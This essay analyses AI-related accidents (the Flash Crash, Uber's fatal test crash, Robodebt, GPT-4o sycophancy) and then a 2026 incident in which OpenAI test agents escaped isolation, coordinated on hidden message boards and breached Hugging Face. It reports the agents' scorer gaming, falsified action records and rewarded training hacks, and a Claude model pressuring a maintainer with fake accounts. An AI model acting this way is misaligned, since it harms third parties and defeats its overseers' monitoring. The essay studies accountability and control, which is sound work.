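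Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting near misses with AI, although other hazardous industries have them. Companies could not rely on software alone to detect such events. In one study of cloud services that run generative AI, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38 per cent of the incidents. If staff could report near misses in confidence, as pilots can, researchers could begin to estimate how often a company ignores a warning and nothing happens, a figure that research on organizational accidents has always lacked.

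## Investigated accidents in trading, driving, welfare and chatbots

Official investigators can obtain evidence that journalists seldom see, such as trading records, legal advice and video from inside a car. Companies can also publish reviews of their own mistakes. Four well-documented cases from 2010 to 2025 involve interacting systems, pressure to deploy and delegated decisions. Readers can use them to examine whether anyone knew of the hazard, whether pressure removed a safeguard, whether several failures combined, whether a person intended harm, and whether a system acted against its operators' wishes.

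### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. That autumn, staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

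Investors had been nervous all day about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect the company against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went.

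High volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean traders are reselling the same contracts to one another. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If the buyers immediately resell them to one another and volume doubles, the program tries to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers have appeared. The regulators found this pattern among high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

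Kirilenko and colleagues estimate that the firms that normally buy from sellers and resell never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, less than a twelfth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and began to recover.

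Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal.

Much of this fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three previous days, so their programs had not malfunctioned. The mutual fund company's program also followed its instructions. The market had too little slack to absorb the result, and a five-second pause in trading was enough to stop the fall in the E-mini.

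The regulators did not report that anyone at the company had warned about the program. They found that the company had made a sale of the same size within the previous year. The earlier sale combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. It is not clear why the company changed its method, or whether cost or a deadline played a part.

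A price limit in this one program would probably have prevented the crash that day, so by the one-agent test the crash was not structural. The market's vulnerability was structural, because making one seller more careful would have left the market just as exposed to the next large sale.

In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton responded to the report by saying that "there was no one culprit". Six years later, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to fulfil them. Fake offers to sell can push prices down by making other traders think there are more sellers than there are. According to Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), the charges included contributing to the crash.

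It is unclear how much Sarao contributed to the crash, even though he pleaded guilty. Before his plea, Fortune (2016) described a study by Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, and two professors at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who examined that day's trades by the millisecond. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and that he could not have foreseen it. The CFTC's case against him, summarized in MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016), covered manipulation on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014. The market did not collapse this way on the other days, which suggests that spoofing was not enough by itself. The same argument applies to the mutual fund company, whose earlier sale had not caused a crash either. Both may have made the market more fragile.

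Sarao intended to deceive other traders for profit, but there is no sign that he wanted a crash. The case is therefore partly misuse, although misuse does not explain the scale of the harm. It also shows that investigators can miss a dishonest participant. The regulators' report explained the crash without mentioning spoofing, so someone who applied the five questions in 2010 would have confidently answered "no" to the one about intent.

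### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras.

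| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", its label for unknown objects |
| 2.6 | It reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
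| 1.2 | It reclassified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and held back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it did not use its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane in the direction of traffic. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

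Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this crash as their main example of how incentives cause accidents, nine months before the NTSB published its report. They wrote that the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

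The NTSB's findings support part of this. The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency, and Uber had limited one and disabled the other:

- Uber's own software waited one second before any hard braking, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that second, it braked hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision, and not merely to soften one. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres.
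- Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car also had no way to choose between conflicting commands to brake.

So engineers had restricted the braking on purpose, partly to avoid false alarms. But the NTSB's explanation of these two decisions is technical and does not mention rivals or a chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the motive could still be right, since engineers can have more than one motive and would probably find it easier to talk to an investigator about radar than about rivals or their chief executive. But that account rests on press reports, not on the official investigation.

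Uber's software detected an object 5.6 seconds before the car hit Herzberg but did not recognize the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid her with the braking it was allowed to use. Volvo's automatic braking system would probably have done better. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British research organization, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal.

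The best evidence of production pressure concerns a different safeguard, the second person in the car. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator, who used a tablet for the notes. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made the second job easier and that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were probably right to point to production pressure, though the documents tie it more firmly to staffing than to the brakes.

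Uber also knew that its operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Uber had not come to accept these breaches, so the penalties do not fit Vaughan's normalization of deviance very well. But it seldom looked for breaches. A camera filmed the operator throughout every trip, and managers usually checked the video only after someone had reported a problem.

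The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's videos. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails, so each uneventful lap probably made the next one slightly more dangerous.

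The crash meets a strict test for a combination of failures, because Herzberg would probably have lived if any one of three safeguards had worked. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided her. Volvo's braking system would probably have avoided her too. In a simulation by Uber, a later version of its software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

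The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had already caught 18 other operators with their phones, so replacing one person would have done little to reduce the risk, though a different operator might well have been watching the road that night.

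Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash. It had put the second operator back and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic brake could stay on. It had also stopped delaying emergency braking, and reported no increase in false alarms. That comparison is imperfect because Uber was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45. Still, Uber made these changes quickly, which suggests that the original restrictions on braking reflected its priorities as well as the limits of its technology.

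### Robodebt

Robodebt was the nickname for an Australian government scheme, approved in 2015, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme was simple automation with no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which could compel witnesses and documents, published its report in 2023.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual income. Robodebt spread that income evenly over the year and compared the average with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The annual total of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100,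 Robodebt would calculate that the student was overpaid A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although the student owes nothing.

Officials had previously used tax records mainly to find cases worth checking, and staff could then ask employers for details. Robodebt removed most of this checking and required recipients to prove that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the system used the average to calculate a debt. Reviews rose from roughly 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

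In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left out this advice and indicated that no new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the rulings were not published, other recipients had little chance of hearing about them.

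Officials also dismissed many complaints. People had similarly ignored or discounted reports of incidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the machine's design.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. In 2021, the judge who approved a settlement in the same court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

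Of the four cases, Robodebt has the clearest evidence that people knew of the problem beforehand. The lawyers had identified it in writing before the scheme began. The evidence of pressure is nearly as clear. The government expected the scheme to save more than a billion dollars, and the commission criticized the rushed implementation and how far public servants went to oblige ministers on "a quest for savings".

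Several failures also combined in Robodebt. Averaging would have done much less harm if staff had checked each case, and removing the staff would have mattered less if the calculation had been sound. But this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because people had foreseen the problem and had more than four years to stop it. Perrow had put welfare agencies among the loosely coupled organizations, where people have time to correct mistakes, but Robodebt replaced many of those people with automation.

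Vaughan's account does not fit well either. The commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light, so at least some officials had not come to believe that the scheme was acceptable. Perrow's objection to Vaughan, that powerful people sometimes see a warning and override it, is closer to what happened. Intent is harder to judge. Little evidence suggests that officials wanted to impoverish people who owed nothing, but anyone who knew that the debts had no legal basis and let the letters go out came close to misusing the system.

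A machine-learning system might have made fewer errors than Robodebt, but its errors would have been harder to contest. Welfare recipients could see what was wrong with Robodebt's method of dividing an annual salary by 26. Requiring people to disprove automated accusations would cause similar trouble with any technology that makes mistakes. The case is therefore evidence about what happens when governments delegate decisions, but it cannot show how learning systems go wrong.

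The Australian case also shows that people might fail to take decisions back from a machine because they are unwilling to, even when they are able to. The government was able to stop the averaging, since it did so soon after deciding to, but it was unwilling to while the savings were in its budget and the legal problem was out of sight.

### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

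OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to score higher. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change of this kind can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the main score gives the honest answer 8 and the flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9.

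| Weight on the main score | Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With a weight of 30 per cent on users' ratings, training still favours honesty. With 40 per cent, it favours flattery.

The update also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Perrow described this kind of interaction, though in this case there was plenty of time to catch it before the release.

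The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the good results. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The testers' doubts were vaguer than the lawyers' advice on Robodebt, which makes them harder to count as an ignored warning. They were mostly about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy as such during this round of testing. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but in general terms, so it seems fair to say the risk was partly known beforehand.

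The way OpenAI weighed the evidence resembles what happened the night before the *Challenger* launch, when engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe. OpenAI's testers had only an impression to set against the numbers cited by people in favour of release. Those numbers measured whether users liked the model, a poor guide to whether it was good for them. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar mistake at Boeing, which cited a subsystem's good record on a military tanker as evidence that it was safe on the 737 MAX, where it worked differently.

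OpenAI's review does not mention a deadline or a rival, but a company reviewing its own conduct would find it easier to admit to a misjudgement than to haste. Users' approval has obvious commercial value, and Sharma and colleagues' later finding about ratings of Claude suggests that other companies are also tempted to pursue it. Nothing on record connects that temptation to the decision to release the update, so it is unknown whether commercial pressure contributed.

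Nobody intended the harm. The model was misaligned, in that it behaved in a way OpenAI did not want. But its training had rewarded that kind of answer, so there is no reason to suppose it had an aim of its own.

OpenAI's mistake lasted days, compared with years for Robodebt. Users could see the flattery and post examples online, and OpenAI could return to the previous version while giving up very little. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence came from testers' judgement rather than measurements. In the language of high-reliability theory, that gives more authority to the people with relevant expertise, though the promise leaves largely unclear what would happen if a rival were about to release something better.

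### When a culprit explains more

The actor-based framework fits the wave of cyberattacks in autumn 2026 much better. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or illicitly resold access to commercial models.

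These people intended to break into other people's computers, and the agents helped them. As far as the agency's account shows, the agents did not act against the wishes of the people running them, so this was not rogue AI. An investigator would learn little by starting with the attackers' safety culture.

Organizational theory is more useful for explaining why the attacks succeeded. The agency said that the attacks used existing methods, made faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The general hazard was therefore well known, and many victims had presumably put off precautions that took time or money. An organization's own records would be needed to show whether it had ignored a specific warning.

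Cheaper attacks can also make an organization less safe without any change in its own behaviour. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs US$1,000 in skilled labour and succeeds one time in a hundred, earning the attacker US$50,000. The attacker would earn US$500 on average, less than the attack costs, so it is not worth attempting. If an AI agent cuts the cost to US$100, the same attack makes an average profit of US$400. The firm had been relying on the high cost of attacks to protect it, probably without realizing it.

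Like voice fraud, the rise in attacks therefore has a structural side, because attacks still cost less after one group is arrested, and that can tempt others. Better defences across many organizations would reduce the harm whoever the attackers were. But the attacks depended on people who wanted to steal or cause damage, so misuse explains why they happened. Organizational theory mainly helps to explain who suffered from them.

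### The answers and how the cases were chosen

| Case | Did someone know of the hazard? | Did pressure remove a safeguard? | Did failures combine? | Did a person intend harm? | Did a system act against its operators' wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | No warning on record | Unknown | Yes | Deception, but probably not the crash | No, the selling program followed its instructions |
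| Uber | Yes | Yes, in the case of the second operator | Yes | No | Yes, while doing its assigned task |
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not, though some officials hid the legal problem | No |
| GPT-4o | Partly | Unknown | Probably | No | Yes, while doing its assigned task |
| Attacks in autumn 2026 | In general terms | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No, as far as is known |

The first four rows support the organizational framework, but they are not a representative sample. Governments set up royal commissions when a public body appears to have failed badly. Voice-cloning scams go to the police, if anyone investigates them, and the police look for a culprit. Counting the causes found by public inquiries would therefore exaggerate the role of organizations, just as counting news reports probably exaggerates the role of individuals.

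Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they are responsible for fixing. The NTSB's purpose is to recommend safety improvements, not to assign blame, so it tends to focus on training, supervision and regulation, although it still named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash. The effect is clearer in the Flash Crash investigations. Regulators studying how the market had failed described interacting programs, while prosecutors looking for lawbreaking brought a case against Sarao.

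Access to internal evidence shifted attention from the car's vision system to the company after the Uber crash, but it shifted some attention towards one man after the Flash Crash. Proper investigation might therefore not find organizational causes for every incident in the databases.

The four accidents are also a weak test of the rogue AI explanation. The trading program sold 9 per cent of trading volume and the welfare formula divided a salary by 26, so neither could have an aim of its own. Uber's software could misjudge its surroundings but could not form plans beyond driving. Only GPT-4o was a general-purpose AI model, and as a chatbot it could do little by itself. The 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents is a more demanding test.

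## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. Both frameworks could cover this case. The agents acted against their operators' wishes, as a rogue AI would, but OpenAI had received several warnings.

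### From the first signs to the shutdown

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model, to decide which safeguards the model needs. It switches off some safeguards during the test, because a model that refused to attack anything would look harmless. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

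The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training, and used a shared internal system as a message board | A team noticed both around that time, but the training continued |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared system | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that it need not stop |
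| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared system until it failed | Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, and repaired it |
| 7 July | | Restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data were affected |
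| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Began stopping the test after an alert, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and then told the public |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the research model's work, then its training, then a last copy that was still running |

During the break-in, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

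By 5 July, at least two groups of OpenAI staff had come across the message board, one in May and one in June, but the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know it existed or why it mattered. Barkett and colleagues would call this structural secrecy.

Those leaders treated the compromise as a security problem. Staff fixed the known weaknesses and rebuilt the system, which also happened to erase the message board. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the board, so the model had probably learned that a message board could be useful. Its agents built another the day after the tests restarted.

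OpenAI reacted faster on 19 July, when it began stopping the test less than six hours after the alert. It then took ten days to find and shut down every copy of the research model.

### What employees had warned about

The best evidence of production pressure appeared in late September. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

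The emails meet the standard set earlier for an ignored warning because the employees wrote them before the event and named a particular gap. As far as the newspaper's account shows, the employees did not predict that agents would attack another company.

OpenAI already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct during much of its other work, but not during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from this incident.

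Other reports of warnings are less specific. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal security complaints back to before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. This adds little, because someone in a large organization has usually worried about security. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* gives more telling evidence. An OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped their test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. Others told Reuters that nobody monitored the test systems by default. A series of escapes that did no lasting damage could easily have led to the normalization of deviance, although a company that patches each hole has not simply accepted the problem.

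OpenAI also fired three employees who had been outspoken about safety. The employees say they were fired as punishment, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). If the employees are right, the firings would discourage others from bringing bad news, one of the failures Kroll and colleagues list.

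People outside OpenAI could have anticipated part of what happened. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and published tests had already suggested that the best models were capable of such an attack. It was harder to foresee that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart would cooperate. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization.

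### Alignment, security or management?

Many people in the AI safety community see the incident as a failure of alignment. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside researchers who investigated it called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. On this view, the main problem is the agents' willingness to attack, which will become more dangerous as they become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

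OpenAI's study of its own training supports this view. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not set one. It took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time, and training rewarded that too. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often, and serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply.

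This evidence also fits the organizational framework, because a company chose the tasks and the rewards. OpenAI tries to fix broken training tasks but says the scale of training makes it hard to catch them all. According to Yang's (2026) Chinese-language summary of the New York Times report, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longstanding critic of its safety policies, thought the company had controlled its models badly and trained them so carelessly that they tended to do such things.

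Many security practitioners think OpenAI neglected basic precautions, and don't regard the attack as a new milestone in what AI can do. The missing monitoring supports this view, as does OpenAI's own conclusion that it needs several independent barriers in case an agent gets through one. But the agents also exploited previously unknown weaknesses. Ordinary precautions would not have closed those, though they could have limited how far the agents got and how long they went unnoticed.

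Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, call the incident a management failure. They count 64 days from the first sign of trouble on 26 May to the shutdown of the last copy on 29 July, and identify several points when managers could have stopped the tests for good. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, not from any intent of the model, so words such as "rogue" hide the people responsible. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. Nguyen and colleagues think that if the investigators begin with why the model behaved as it did, they will help OpenAI present the breach as novel and unforeseeable.

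Krueger made much the same complaint about the word "accident". The complaint is strong here because of the timeline, but Nguyen and colleagues overstate what staff could have known in June. In their entry for the 27 June alert, they mention about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages, but those figures describe the second message board, which agents used from 8 to 13 July.

Their view of the models is also too simple. Human decisions shaped all the agents in the test, yet some joined the attack and others refused. Explaining why a model misbehaved does not have to excuse the company that trained it. Whatever a court decides about liability, a manager deciding which models can safely run with less supervision needs to understand why the agents acted differently.

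In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two technical camps. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that the incident is mainly about security, but reject the claim that companies need only apply 30-year-old methods. In their view, known methods of controlling agents would have prevented this breach, but companies will need better ones as agents improve. They share the safety community's sense of urgency, though they expect further work on control to achieve more than further work on alignment.

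They also say what they got wrong in their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They concentrated on AI that companies deploy widely and paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing it. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they gave too little weight to how unevenly it progresses across fields.

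The point about precautions weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument that market forces would keep people supervising AI. Customers can reject an unreliable product, but an internal test has no customers, and in this case much of the damage fell on another company. Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incident supports their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become public while the harm is fairly small, and the incidents discovered so far fit that expectation.

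### How close the agents came to being rogue

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains the most detailed evidence about the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning.

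They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the second message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board quickly took part. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some recruited agents that had little time left, persuading them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the group useful information.

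Agents often recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI describes one that paused because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and resumed. A few agents left the group. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Others tried to stop the transfer of private data.

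All this looks a good deal like rogue AI, though less so given that the agents were trying to pass the test. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

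The instructions allowed only one way of reaching each answer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a forbidden way to produce the answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would check their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

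Whether this amounts to "an aim of its own" depends on how one describes the task. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, while the agents were trying to get a passing score. These goals usually lead to the same behaviour when a task can be solved honestly, but an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. The agents were pursuing a measure that OpenAI had chosen and trained them to seek, much as the systems in Christiano's essay pursue whatever people can measure.

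The best evidence that the agents had a separate aim is that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information for the group. But the group's main projects were still ways to pass the test. Neither investigation found evidence that the agents wanted influence for its own sake or were trying to avoid shutdown. The agents did look for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications. The reasoning that the researchers saw was always about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people.

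Many of these agents clearly knew they were acting against their operators' wishes, but there is only weak evidence that they had an aim of their own, which an AI must also have to count as rogue. Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment, which does not require one.

These conclusions depend on records that OpenAI selected. The company set the dates for the outside investigation and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, which did not include how training had produced the behaviour or whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it removed some context about the research model's training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out that the investigators examined a narrow period.

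There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. If it did, what happened could be worse than they describe.

### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

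In another incident the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. The model sent malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

The model took several steps towards the same end, which is hard to explain as a simple mistake. To that extent the incident supports the rogue view, but it provides less evidence about whether the model had an aim of its own.

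### The five questions

| Question | Answer for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Did someone inside know of the hazard? | Yes. Employees had warned about monitoring, and staff had seen agents reach the internet |
| Did pressure shape the decision about a safeguard? | Yes for monitoring, unknown for the decisions to let the tests run on and to restart them |
| Did several failures combine? | Yes |
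| Did a person intend the harm? | No |
| Did a system act against its operators' wishes? | Yes, while trying to pass its assigned test by forbidden means |

In their reply, the executives linked their refusal to add monitoring to a release date, but no published evidence shows why staff let the test continue on 27 June or why the company restarted its tests on 7 July. Those involved may have been in a hurry, or they may have believed that they had fixed the problem. OpenAI had switched off other safeguards to measure what the models could do, a reason unrelated to deadlines.

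The breach would probably not have happened if OpenAI had removed the unsolved tasks, monitored the agents' reasoning, or understood the message board before restarting. Training that had not rewarded similar conduct might also have prevented it. None of these failures was enough to cause the breach by itself; an impossible task, for instance, does no harm if the agent gives up.

The earlier warnings count against a strict reading of Perrow, as they did in Robodebt. But part of the breach resembles a normal accident. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together on shared tasks, and it thinks this taught them to cooperate in general, even in tests where each was supposed to work alone. Nobody planned that interaction, and staff who saw signs of it did not understand them in time.

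### Would one improvement have been enough?

A more obedient model would probably have prevented this breach, because an agent that stops when it has no permitted way to finish its task has no reason to attack anyone. The agents that refused to take part show that such behaviour was possible even in these conditions.

Making agents somewhat more obedient would not have been enough, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack by itself. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.9999 to the power of 20,000). That agent can then draw in others by posting what it has found. On the second message board, a group of more than a thousand agents grew from a single agent's request for help.

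A company can also change how obedient a model is without retraining it. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. If the number of attacking agents had fallen from 700 in the same proportion, at most seven would have remained. The attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing discoveries, so it would have been much harder for seven to carry out, though perhaps not impossible.

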